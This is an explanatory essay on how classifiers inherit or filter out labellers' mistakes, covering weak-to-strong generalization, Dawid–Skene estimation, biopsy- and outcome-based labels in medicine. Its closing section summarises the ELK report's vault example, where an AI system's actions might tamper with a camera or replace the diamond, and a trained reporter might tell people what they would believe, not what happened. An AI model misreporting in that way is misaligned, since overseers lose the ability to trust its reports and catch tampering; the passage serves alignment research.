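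Suppose a supervisor estimates the weight of strawberries from photographs. Half of the photographs show a dark plate and the rest a pale one. Independently of the plate, a leaf hides the stalk in half of all the photographs. The supervisor guesses 1 gram too high when the plate is dark and 1 gram too low when it is pale. It also adds 2 grams when it sees a leaf and subtracts 2 grams when it doesn't. Its estimates are therefore off by 3 grams in half of the photographs and by 1 gram in the other half, so the mean squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5.

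The student has a feature for the colour of the plate but none for the leaf. It learns the mistake about plates, which adds 1 to its risk. It can't learn the mistake about leaves, because among pictures that look the same to it, half of the labels are 2 grams too high and half are 2 grams too low. If the student would have a risk of 2 even with clean labels, for reasons unconnected with plates or leaves, its total risk is 3, compared with the supervisor's 5. If we swap the sizes of the two mistakes, the student's risk rises to 6 while the supervisor's stays at 5.

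| Mistake about plates | Mistake about leaves | Supervisor's risk | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gram | 2 grams | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| 2 grams | 1 gram | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |

Li and Cai give an abstract example with the same totals. They conclude that a supervisor's accuracy doesn't determine how good its student will be, so choosing the most accurate supervisor can be a mistake. In their simulations, supervisors' accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 with their value to the student when the errors pointed evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. All the experiments use synthetic data, and Li and Cai leave open how often the most accurate supervisor is the wrong choice in practice. The formula also requires squared loss and a student that depends linearly on its labels, so it doesn't cover a deep network that adjusts all its weights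 to reduce cross-entropy.

Filtering works only because the student is limited. If S contained every possible function, the student would match its supervisor exactly, just as a fully flexible network trained on people's labels converges to P(Ỹ|x). A good student therefore has features that fit the true classes well and the supervisor's mistakes badly. DINO's features seem to do this when AlexNet labels ordinary ImageNet pictures. On the animal pictures, they fit the true classes very well but apparently also fit AlexNet's mistakes.

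### Misfit and gain

The disagreement between a student and its supervisor, called the misfit, is easy to measure because it requires no true labels. With squared loss, it is ‖g − Pg‖². If the student can represent the right answers perfectly, then Qf is zero and the misfit equals ‖Qe‖², which is exactly how much lower the student's risk is than its supervisor's.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend this result to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. They prove that the gain, meaning the reduction in cross-entropy loss, is at least as large as the misfit. The proof again assumes that the student can represent the right answers, and it also requires a set of functions that contains every mixture of its members, which ordinary linear classifiers don't form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju approximate such a set by mixing 100 classifiers,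 which adds an error term that grows with the number of classes. They also train the student on the reverse of the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence, swapping the student's answer and the label.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested the result on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with AlexNet as the supervisor and two students pretrained with DINO. The student with the larger misfit had the lower loss and the higher accuracy, as the theory suggests. But the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, so it overstated how much the students had improved. One likely reason is that the students couldn't represent the right answers perfectly, since they still had a noticeable loss after training on true labels. Scoring the models against the answers of the best student trained on true labels, instead of against the labels themselves, brought misfit and gain closer together.

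With the strawberry weights, the misfit is much larger than the gain. In the first case, the misfit is 6, with 4 from the filtered mistake about leaves and 2 from the student's limitations, but the gain is only 2. In the second case, the misfit is 3 and the gain is −1. A student can therefore disagree with its supervisor a good deal and still be worse than the supervisor.

More unlabelled pictures wouldn't reveal which kind of disagreement it is. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same pictures, supervisor and student, but different right answers. In one, the student's risk is 3 lower than the supervisor's, and in the other it is 1 higher. The half-hidden strawberry and the wax one posed the same difficulty, because they produced identical labels. A small number of clean labels can resolve it. The number needed to choose the best combination of several supervisors depends on how many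 supervisors there are, not on how many features the student has.

### Learning hard cases from easy ones

A classifier can sometimes correct a labeller's systematic mistake if the labeller makes it on only some of the pictures that show the relevant feature. Suppose wax strawberries have a seam that the labeller doesn't notice, but many also have a price sticker, which the labeller uses to recognise them as fake. A classifier that detects seams can learn from the pictures with stickers that a seam means wax, and then apply this to the wax strawberries without stickers, which the labeller mislabels.

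Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove that a classifier can do better than its labeller in a simple model. Their artificial pictures contain an easy feature, a hard feature or both, along with random noise. The supervisor is a linear network that can't use the hard feature, so its labels are no better than chance on pictures with only that feature. The student, which is trained on those labels, has one hidden layer and can use both features. With plenty of data, at some point early in training the student classifies every training picture correctly, including those the supervisor mislabelled. The proof requires pictures with both features to be much more common than pictures with only the hard one.

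In one of the simulations, 40% of the pictures had only easy features, 30% had only hard ones and 30% had both. The supervisor was right 85% of the time. A student trained on 20,000 of the supervisor's labels became almost perfect on new pictures while still disagreeing with roughly 15% of the labels it was training on. As training continued, it fitted more of the wrong labels and its accuracy on new pictures fell. Oh and colleagues' informal explanation is that once the student has fitted the correct labels, they have little further effect on its weights, and the remaining wrong labels begin to cause most of the changes.

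Stopping early wasn't always necessary. A student trained on 2,000 pictures did better than its supervisor even after fitting every label, though one trained on 75 pictures did not. Oh and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pairs of MNIST digits, some of which they made almost invisible. The student was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than its supervisor with 500 training pictures, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The student's results varied by one to four points over five runs, so this is weak evidence that its advantage rises and then falls as training pictures are added.

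In the strawberry example, the student has to learn what a seam looks like from the labelled pictures. A pretrained student may have learned this already in pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses a task with an easy part specific to that task and a hard part shared by many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns the easy part from the supervisor's labels and can combine it with the hard part, which it keeps from pretraining.

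This may help explain why AlexNet's students do better than AlexNet. DINO learns to represent pictures without labels, so AlexNet's mistakes don't affect which pictures DINO's features place close together. The linear classifier only has to learn which label belongs to which group. It can label a whole group correctly if AlexNet labels most of the group correctly and spreads its mistakes over several other classes, but it will probably learn the wrong label if AlexNet gives that same label to most of the group.

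Moniri and Hassani also studied students with no better features than their supervisors. Both were linear models trained with a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely a model fits the noise in its data. Whatever its own penalty, the student could beat the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was below the best value. In that case the supervisor had fitted some noise, which the student smoothed away. Stopping training early has a similar smoothing effect, and in earlier work that Moniri and Hassani describe, it was essential when the student was a much wider network than its supervisor.

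### Similarity between student and supervisor

If a student inherits the mistakes that its own features can represent, it should gain more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with language models, using 12 pairs of supervisor and student on 15 text tasks. They built on a measure called error consistency, which other researchers had designed for comparing image classifiers with people:

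k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs is the share of cases in which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would both be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, so k measures only agreement beyond 82%. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

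The more alike a student and its supervisor were before training, the less the student gained, with a correlation of −0.85. Part of this correlation arose because the accuracy gap between student and supervisor varied from pair to pair. With that gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, which is still statistically significant. The remaining correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the smaller gains. To test that, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its supervisor without making it less capable.

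Goel and colleagues also trained each student on true answers, a comparison that is missing for Lim and colleagues' deer. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong but the student got right after training on true answers, the same student was right 71.9% of the time when it learned from the supervisor's labels instead. The supervisor's labels therefore seem to have caused its errors on the other 28%. Students also learned some of what the supervisor knew. On questions that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong even after training on true answers, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time.

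### True classes in the hidden layers

AlexNet's students also allow a simple version of the internal test, which checks whether a network's activations track the true class when its answers don't. The linear classifier trained on true labels is a probe of the frozen network, and on the animal pictures it was right about twice as often as the classifier trained on AlexNet's labels. The activations therefore held much information about the true class that the student's answers didn't reflect.

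Freezing the network guarantees that its activations keep this information, because wrong labels can then change only the final classifier. A network that adjusts all its weights to fit wrong labels might lose some of it. According to Moniri and Hassani, Burns and colleagues found that students gained substantially more when training changed their features than when it changed only the last layer. This suggests that imperfect labels don't necessarily damage the hidden layers, but it is evidence about the students' answers, not their activations.

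Oh and colleagues' simulation suggests that information about the true classes can fade during training. Only the student's hidden layer was trainable, so when continued training made the student worse, the change must have happened there. But the accuracy of the student's answers doesn't show how well a probe could still separate the true classes. Researchers could measure this in an image classifier by training the whole network on systematically wrong labels and using clean labels to fit a linear probe to its activations at several points during training. If the probe stayed accurate while the network's answers followed the wrong labels, the hidden layers would still separate the true classes.

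### People as the supervisor

A labeller's mistakes are of the same two kinds as AlexNet's. A student can filter out mistakes that depend on something it has no feature for, such as which worker saw a picture or how tired that worker was. It is more likely to learn mistakes that follow visible features, because a strong network can usually represent those features. For example, a student could largely inherit the clustered mislabelling of deer in CIFAR-10N.

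The wax strawberry is harder still, because the student network needs the same feature to recognise the wax and to learn the labellers' mistake about it. A network with no feature for the seam would misjudge the wax even with clean labels, so its error belongs to ‖Qf‖². With that feature, it would learn the right answer from clean labels, but from the labellers' actual labels it learns to answer "strawberry" with a confidence of 0.80, and the error moves to ‖Pe‖². A stronger network would help only if labellers recognised enough of the other seamed fruit, as in the example with the price stickers, and if training didn't go on to fit the exceptions.

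The CIFAR-10N results let us calculate what share of the gap a network closed when people supervised it. Wei and colleagues' network was 92.9% accurate when trained on the original labels, and we use that figure as the ceiling.

| Training labels | Share of labels that are right | Accuracy of the network | Share of the gap closed, human mistakes | Share of the gap closed, artificial mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
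| One labeller per picture | 82.8% | 85.0% | 22% | 81% |
| Worst of three | 59.8% | 77.7% | 54% | 81% |
| Majority of three | 91.0% | 87.8% | below 0 | about 60% |

The network was slightly more accurate than a single labeller and less accurate than a majority vote of three. It closed much more of the gap when the mistakes were artificial and unrelated to the picture. The better result for the worst labels fits the distinction between errors a network inherits and errors it filters out, because that set combines the mistakes of three workers and a network can filter out many of those.

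These networks had no pretraining, and other methods do better. DivideMix was 12 points more accurate than its labels when each picture had one labeller. If CIFAR-10's original labels are taken as correct, a network can clearly become more accurate than the person who labelled its pictures, at least when the pictures are tiny and the labelling is quick.

AlexNet also makes different mistakes from people. In Liu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10N, error consistency is about 0.56 between two networks but only 0.11 between a network and the human labels. If the pattern Goel and colleagues found holds here, this difference should make people better supervisors than a similar network. But much of the difference probably comes from individual labellers' slips. The mistakes that most labellers make matter more here, and the lookalike animals in *dopanim* suggest that networks may find some of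 the same cases hard.

Networks used as supervisors don't vary the way human labellers do either. Jeon and colleagues usually changed only the random seed used to train each AlexNet, and they doubt that this captures how human labellers differ, especially where expertise matters. The 61% that AlexNet's student recovered on ImageNet is therefore a poor guide to how much of people's systematic error a student would remove, and it is probably too high for mistakes that most labellers share.

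## Labels corrected for the labeller or taken from the object

A capable network filters out some of its labellers' mistakes but tends to reproduce those that follow visible features and that most labellers share. Researchers can also bring a classifier's output closer to the true class by estimating how the labellers err and correcting for it, or by taking the label from something other than a person looking at the picture, such as a biopsy.

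### Estimating each labeller's reliability

Dawid and Skene published the classic method for the first approach in 1979, and Beyer and colleagues used it to combine the votes in their relabelled ImageNet. It works from the labels alone, without the pictures, but it needs a record of who gave each label. Goswami and colleagues note that datasets seldom include one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Guess each picture's true class, for example by majority vote.
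2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each labeller gives label j to pictures of class i. The result is a separate table of error rates for each labeller k, with entries πₖ(i, j).
3. Use these tables to recalculate the probability of each true class for each picture. If labeller k gave the picture the label lₖ, the probability of class i is proportional to P(Y = i) · Πₖ πₖ(i, lₖ).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, now weighting each picture by its probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

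Statisticians call this alternation expectation–maximisation, or EM. Suppose labellers A, B and C each say whether ten pictures show a strawberry. For simplicity, assume that the two classes are equally common and that each labeller has a single accuracy instead of a full table. All three agree on five pictures. A alone disagrees on one, B alone on two and C alone on two.

By majority vote, A is right on nine pictures and B and C are right on eight each. On the picture where A disagrees, the odds that B and C are right are therefore

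(0.8/0.2) · (0.8/0.2) / (0.9/0.1) = 16/9

which is a probability of 0.64. Repeating the steps changes the verdict:

| Round | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B and of C | Probability that B and C are right where A disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.761 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.749 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.901 | 0.744 | 0.48 |
| Final | 0.947 | 0.724 | 0.28 |

The procedure ends up overruling the majority because of who agrees with whom. A agrees with B on seven pictures and with C on seven, but B and C agree on only six. If two labellers with accuracies a and b err independently, the rate at which they agree minus the rate at which they disagree is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). This difference is 0.4 for A and B, 0.4 for A and C, and 0.2 for B and C, so

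(2a − 1)² = 0.4 · 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.8

and A's accuracy is 0.947. The equation has a second solution, in which A is right only 5.3% of the time and B and C 27.6% of the time. It fits the labels equally well. The procedure arrives at the first solution only because it starts from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that labellers are usually right.

The procedure also assumes that labellers err independently once the true class is fixed, and a shared mistake violates this. In another set of ten pictures, three show wax strawberries with a visible seam. A notices the seam every time, while B and C always miss it. B and C also make one mistake each on other pictures, so A is right on all ten and B and C on six each. The procedure nevertheless estimates A's accuracy at 63% and B's and C's at 89%, and gives a 97% probability that the wax strawberries are real. If mistakes are independent,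 only high accuracy can explain why B and C agree so often. If A had missed the seams too, the labellers would not have disagreed about the wax strawberries at all.

### Training through a transition matrix

A related method works with one label per picture. The network gives its confidence pᵢ(x) in each true class, and the training program uses the transition matrix T to convert these into predicted labels before it calculates the loss. In the form that Li and Zhu give, the loss is

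L = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ pᵢ(xₙ), where j is the label of picture xₙ

After training, engineers drop T and use the confidences pᵢ directly. The loss is lowest when the predicted label probabilities match the labeller's, so that Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ pᵢ(x) = P(Ỹ = j | x) for every class j. If T is correct and invertible, the only solution is pᵢ(x) = P(Y = i | x), the probability of the true class.

The blurred animal was a cat with probability 0.55, but its label was "cat" with probability only 0.44, because labellers called a fifth of cats "lynx". The matrix in the loss corrects for this by requiring the network's confidence p in "cat" to satisfy 0.8 · p = 0.44. This gives p = 0.55, so the network answers "cat".

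In Li and Zhu's survey, some methods learn the matrix as an extra layer of the network, and others estimate it from a network already trained on the noisy labels. The second approach often relies on anchor points, which are pictures that almost certainly belong to a known class. For a picture that is certainly a cat, a well-trained predictor of labels should assign 0.8 to "cat" and 0.2 to "lynx", and these numbers are the cat row of the matrix. Goswami and colleagues point out that the number of anchor points needed grows with the number of classes and soon becomes impractical.

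Estimating a whole row from one picture only works if labellers misjudge all cats at the same rate. The seamed strawberries violate this assumption. Suppose labellers are right about 99% of strawberries and 99% of other things overall, but 80% of the labels on pictures with the line are "strawberry". The correction then only moves the confidence from 0.80 to (0.80 − 0.01)/0.98, or 0.81, when the right answer is 0.02.

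A separate matrix for pictures with the line could in principle fix this. Suppose labellers called every creased real strawberry "strawberry" and did the same for 79.6% of the seamed wax ones. The corrected confidence would be (0.80 − 0.796)/(1 − 0.796), or the correct 0.02. But estimating that rate as 75% would raise the corrected confidence tenfold, to 0.20. And if labellers said "strawberry" equally often for creased real fruit and seamed wax, the two rows of the matrix would be identical, and the labels on these pictures would give no information about which fruit was real.

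### A separate output for each doctor

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to model individual labellers inside a neural network. The task was to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, on a five-point scale from photographs of the retina. Eye doctors find this hard. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor grading a photograph for a second time repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time.

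The training set had 126,522 photographs, graded by 54 ophthalmologists or final-year trainees. The network had 31 sets of outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs and one for the rest combined. The sets shared the same hidden layers, and each learned to predict the grades of its own doctor or group. For a new photograph, the researchers averaged the 31 predictions. In a further step, they learned how much weight to give each modelled doctor.

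| Training method | Wrong grades on test photographs |
|---|---|
| Predict the average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| The same, with grades re-estimated by an EM procedure | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, with a transition matrix common to all doctors | 22.76% |
| One output per doctor, averaged equally | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, with learned weights | 20.58% |

Re-estimating the grades by EM barely helped, perhaps because only a few doctors had graded each photograph. Adding a transition matrix made the network with separate outputs worse. The best method made about one-seventh fewer errors than the simple average. Letting the weights vary from photograph to photograph did not improve the results further.

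The weights depend on how well the modelled doctors predict their colleagues. For each training photograph, the training procedure adjusted the weights so that the models of the doctors who hadn't graded it came as close as possible to the opinion of those who had. So a doctor who alone noticed some sign of disease would get less weight for noticing it. The test grades don't reliably reveal such cases either, because they came from three retina specialists who looked at the same photographs and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. The improvement is therefore in predicting the specialists' careful judgment.

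### A few trusted labels

All these methods find a labeller's mistakes by comparing labels with other labels, but labels alone can't show whether the majority is right or has been misled. Even a small set of trusted labels, from a source that isn't prone to the same mistakes, adds information these methods lack.

Trusted labels are useful even when mistakes are random. Guan and colleagues calculated that a label that is right only 20% of the time, with its errors spread evenly, carries 0.044 nats of information about a digit's true class. A label that is always right carries 2.3. By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels carry as much information as about 1,150 correct ones, and in their experiment about 1,000 correct labels did as well as the noisy set. When most labellers make the same mistake, no number of their labels can substitute for correct ones, because more labels only reinforce the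 mistake.

GLC, a method in Li and Zhu's survey, uses trusted labels to estimate the transition matrix by direct counting. This removes the need for anchor points, but a single matrix for the whole dataset still fails on the seamed strawberries. Finding out the true class of the suspicious pictures works better. Cutting open ten of the seamed strawberries would nearly always show that at least nine were wax.

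Knowing which ones to cut open is difficult. If 1% of the training pictures show the line, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Methods such as confident learning, which look for disagreement between a network and the labels, also tend to miss these pictures. Grouping similar pictures and checking a few from every group would find them more reliably.

In practice, "clean" labels are often human labels made with more care. Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites, has a million training labels taken from keywords in the surrounding text. Li and Zhu put the share of wrong labels among these at 38.5%. The dataset also has 47,570 training labels that people refined by hand, but these may still contain mistakes that careful labellers share.

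### Skin lesions labelled by biopsy

Doctors can often learn what a medical image showed without relying on anyone's judgment of the image. Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, used 804 close-up images of skin lesions, half melanomas and half harmless moles. Each image had two labels. One was the result of a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for examination under a microscope. The other was the majority verdict of dermatologists at nine German hospitals who had seen only the image. About 21 dermatologists judged each image.

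The majority was wrong on 277 of the 804 images, mistaking 141 melanomas for moles and 136 moles for melanomas. With so many votes per image, individual mistakes should mostly have cancelled out, so much of the remaining error probably comes from mistakes that dermatologists share.

Hekler and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on each kind of label, then tested both models against both kinds, using 384 of the images held out of training at the time.

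| Labels used for training | Matches the dermatologists' majority | Matches the biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The dermatologists' majority label matched the biopsy on 65.1% of these 384 images. The network trained on their labels was about as accurate as they were. The network trained on biopsy results was almost nine points better, although its input contained nothing that the dermatologists hadn't seen. The images must therefore contain evidence about the disease that the majority of dermatologists didn't use. Testing the two networks only against the dermatologists' labels would have favoured the less accurate one by a wide margin.

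The four percentages also show how each network behaved where the dermatologists were wrong. The majority misjudged 134 of the test images. There are only two classes, so on each of those images a network's answer matches either the majority or the biopsy, never both or neither. On the other 250 it matches both labels or neither. Solving for the unknown shares gives the following approximate figures:

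| Labels used for training | Right where the majority was right | Repeats the majority's mistake where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' majority | 80% | 65% |
| Biopsy | 79% | 37% |

This comparison uses one network design and one set of pictures with two sets of labels, which was missing for the deer that labellers called horses. Both explanations are partly right. The biopsy-trained network erred on 37% of the images that dermatologists misjudged and about 21% of the others, so some images were difficult for both the network and the dermatologists. Training on the dermatologists' labels raised the 37% to 65% because the network copied their mistakes. Where the dermatologists were right, the choice of labels had little effect on the network's error rate.

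The experiment was small and used only one network design. Doctors had also found every lesion suspicious enough to remove, so the lesions were harder to diagnose than those in an ordinary clinic, where dermatologists do better. Nearly two-thirds of the completed questionnaires came from junior dermatologists. These facts limit what we can conclude from the study about dermatologists' skill, but they affect the comparison between the two networks much less, because both learned from the same lesions.

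### Knee X-rays labelled with pain

*Machine learning for healthcare that matters* (2024) argues that a network trained on clinicians' assessments can perform no better than they do, and it recommends training on outcomes or on what patients report. A network can do better than the clinicians by averaging out their scattered mistakes, though Hekler and colleagues' first network ended up close to their level. The article's main example is a network that predicts patients' own pain scores from knee X-rays.

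Radiologists usually grade arthritis of the knee on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Many patients with a low grade are in severe pain, and doctors have often attributed this to causes outside the knee, such as stress. To test whether something else in the X-rays could explain the pain, researchers trained a network on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 American patients. The main label was a score from 0 to 100 based on the patient's answers to a questionnaire about that knee. The researchers then tested the network on 1,295 other patients.

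The network's score accounted for 16% of the variation in pain and the radiologists' grade for 10%. Once the researchers accounted for the network's score, the grade had no statistically significant relationship with pain. The score still accounted for more of the variation than the grade when they reduced it to five levels, so the network had not simply learned a finer version of the radiologists' scale.

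The network's advantage over the radiologist's grade was larger in explaining the gap in pain between groups of patients. Black patients reported pain 10.6 points worse than other patients on average. Among patients with the same grade the gap was still 9.7 points, but among those with the same network score it was 6.1. The grade accounts for 9% of the gap and the network for 43%. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* overstates the result in saying that the network eliminated the disparity. Still, some of the pain that doctors had attributed to patients' circumstances seems to have visible causes in the knee.

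Patients' labels were not enough by themselves, because a network can learn which features go with pain only from knees that have those features. When the researchers left all Black patients out of the training set, the network explained only 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grade did. With equally large training sets that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

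This study tests labels less directly than the one on skin lesions. It compares a network with radiologists, so some of the advantage might come from the network rather than the pain scores. The network also learned to predict the radiologists' grades and 18 other features they had recorded, as a side task meant to steer it towards medically meaningful patterns. And the Kellgren–Lawrence scale measures joint damage rather than pain, so radiologists who used it correctly made no mistake about pain.

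A later outcome can also serve as a label. In *A deep learning method for predicting knee osteoarthritis radiographic progression from MRI*, two radiologists tried to pick out the patients whose arthritis would get worse within 12 months. They concluded that for most pairs of patients their choice was practically random. A second scan a year later can provide useful training labels that such labellers could not, however many of them voted.

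### A patient's sex in the retina

Labellers could at least attempt the task in all the examples so far, but eye doctors have no known way of telling a man's retina from a woman's in a photograph. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, taking labels such as age and sex from the patients' records. For sex, the AUC was 0.97 in both test groups, one of 12,026 mostly white British volunteers and the other of 999 mostly Hispanic patients with diabetes. AUC is the probability that a network scores a random picture from one class higher than a random picture from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

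The network can't have learned this from a labeller's judgment of the pictures, because no labeller judged them. It might have relied on some accident of how the photographs were taken, which the tests might not reveal because both test groups came from the same sources as the training data. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) provides a partial check. Korot's network was right about 86.5% of the British volunteers and about 78.6% of the patients at a London eye hospital that had contributed no training pictures. It did worse at the hospital mainly on eyes with disease at the centre of the retina, and was right about 85.4% of healthy eyes there. It was also right about 77.0% of 714 photographs that were too poor for specialists to grade.

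Later studies confirm the effect but differ on its size. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, found an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed group of hospital patients. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity, so that the networks couldn't use these to guess the patient's sex. The AUC was 0.72 for one network and 0.75 for another. The cause of the drop is unclear, because matching may have removed useful clues, but the training set was also much smaller, with 2,071 pictures against nearly 1.8 million for Poplin and colleagues. Delavari and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance.

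Researchers only partly know what evidence the networks use. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) reports that a simple statistical model can reach an AUC of 0.78 in young adults using features that people can measure, such as the paths of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it. People could therefore have found some of the evidence by measuring the images. The rest is still hard to identify, even with maps of the image regions that most affect a network's answer, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026).

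A measured label doesn't help if the picture contains little evidence about it. Poplin and colleagues' network estimated age from retinal photographs with an average error of 3.3 years, compared with 7.1 years for always guessing the mean. For long-term blood sugar, its average error was 1.39 percentage points, hardly better than the 1.67 from guessing the mean. The blood tests were presumably accurate enough, but the retina apparently shows little of what they measure.

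### Errors in measured labels

A biopsy result or a pain score can also be wrong, but its errors often do less harm than a labeller's because they don't depend on what the picture shows. This independence is a greater advantage of measurements than their accuracy. Suppose a laboratory mixes up samples so that 10% of biopsy results are wrong, whatever the lesion looks like. This is symmetric noise, which a network can average away with enough data.

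That advantage disappears if the picture affects which tissue gets measured. *Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopy Data for Classifying Cancers* (2022), a review, describes how this happens in endoscopy. The doctor removes tissue that looks suspicious and sends it to a laboratory, but tissue that looks healthy is often labelled "healthy" from its appearance alone. Many of the "healthy" labels therefore record a doctor's judgment, while the "cancer" labels come from the tissue itself. A cancer that looks harmless to doctors will stay in the training set as healthy tissue, and the network will learn to overlook it.

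A biopsy result also depends on human judgment, because a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope, and pathologists disagree with each other. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) warns that diagnostic labels in cancer medicine often reflect subjective interpretations, which differ between experts and even for the same expert over time. For a network trained on photographs of skin, the pathologist's mistakes are probably less harmful than the dermatologist's, because the pathologist makes them while looking at an image the network doesn't see. This doesn't apply to a network that classifies the microscope slides themselves, because it sees the same image as the pathologist.

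*Automatic labels are as effective as manual labels in digital pathology images classification with deep learning* (2025) compares slide labels that a program extracted from records with labels that people assigned, and finds that networks learn equally well from both. When the researchers added wrong labels, accuracy held up until about 10% of the labels were wrong in a two-class task and about 20% in tasks on lung and colon cancer. The study supports replacing manual labelling with automatic extraction, but it doesn't test whether the diagnoses behind the labels were right.

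Pain scores also have weaknesses. *Machine Learning and ECG‐Derived Biomarkers for Objective Pain Assessment* (2026) points out that they depend on how well patients can communicate and that care providers can influence them. A patient's report is the best available evidence of how much a knee hurts, but it is weaker evidence of what is wrong inside the knee, because stress or another illness can change the score without changing the X-ray. To the extent that such influences are unrelated to the X-ray, the network averages them out, and they help explain why it accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain scores.

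Korot and colleagues' labels for patients' sex came from a central health registry, but some participants had later updated their entry, so the labels mixed official records with self-reports. Genetic tests disagreed with the label for one picture in the main test set, and the network's answer matched the genetic result. However, the network got about one label in seven wrong, so a single match could easily be chance.

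## The human simulator in eliciting latent knowledge

A biopsy or a registry entry can replace a labeller's judgment, but for many questions nobody has such a measurement. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a case where people can't check the answer even though an AI system has the information needed to give it. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training such a system to report that information. Training may instead produce a system that reports what a person would believe, much as a classifier may learn the labeller's judgment of a strawberry.

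### A vault, a camera and a diamond

The ELK report's example is a vault that holds a diamond. A camera films the room, and an AI system operates many devices that can stop a burglar, most of them too complicated for people to follow. The system's central component is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from the first part of a video and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the diamond looks safe in these videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve.

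Some sequences of actions would make the diamond look safe after a theft, for instance by replacing it with a fake or tampering with the camera. The predictor must take the tampering into account to predict what the camera shows afterwards, so information about the theft is somewhere in its activations, although the video doesn't show it.

To extract this information, engineers add a reporter, a second set of outputs that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on people's answers, but only about scenes where people can be confident of what happened. A weak AI system operates the devices in these scenes, so any tampering is obvious. The engineers hope the reporter will also answer correctly about scenes that people would misjudge.

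Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that fit the training answers equally well. For simplicity, they assume that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables connected by probabilities.

- The direct translator converts the values of the predictor's variables into the person's concepts. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country".
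- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It then works out what a person would conclude from them and gives that as its answer.

If people judge every training scene correctly, the two reporters give the same answers, so they have the same loss. They differ only after a theft that people can't detect, when the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe. If people make systematic mistakes in training, the simulator has the lower loss because it repeats them, just as a classifier that predicts the labels has a lower loss than one that predicts the object.

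### The classifier as a reporter

The parts of the vault correspond to parts of the classifier's case:

| In the vault | In image classification |
|---|---|
| Where the diamond is | True class (Y) |
| Video | Picture (X) |
| Person who judges the video | Labeller |
| Person's answer | Label (Ỹ) |
| Predictor | Pretrained network |
| Reporter | Classifier trained on that network's activations |
| Direct translator | Classifier whose answers match the object |
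| Human simulator | Classifier whose answers match the labeller's judgment |

AlexNet's students come closest to this arrangement, with AlexNet in place of the person. On the animal pictures, the student followed AlexNet's mistakes even though the frozen network's activations contained enough information to avoid most of them. It behaved more like a simulator of its supervisor than a translator of the activations.

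The comparison has limits, mainly because a classifier and its labeller see the same picture, so neither can tell a perfect replica from a real strawberry. A reporter could get a similar case right, since it has access to the predictor's activations. These can differ between a safe diamond and a stolen one even if the two videos are identical, because different actions led to them. People see the actions too, but can't work out what the actions do.

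A classifier also doesn't need to model anyone's mind to match the labels, as with the deer that labellers called horses. But it can copy such a mistake only on pictures similar enough to the ones labellers got wrong. The human simulator in the ELK report reproduces a person's reasoning about robbers, cameras and diamonds, so it can predict how a person would misjudge a trick that never appeared in training.

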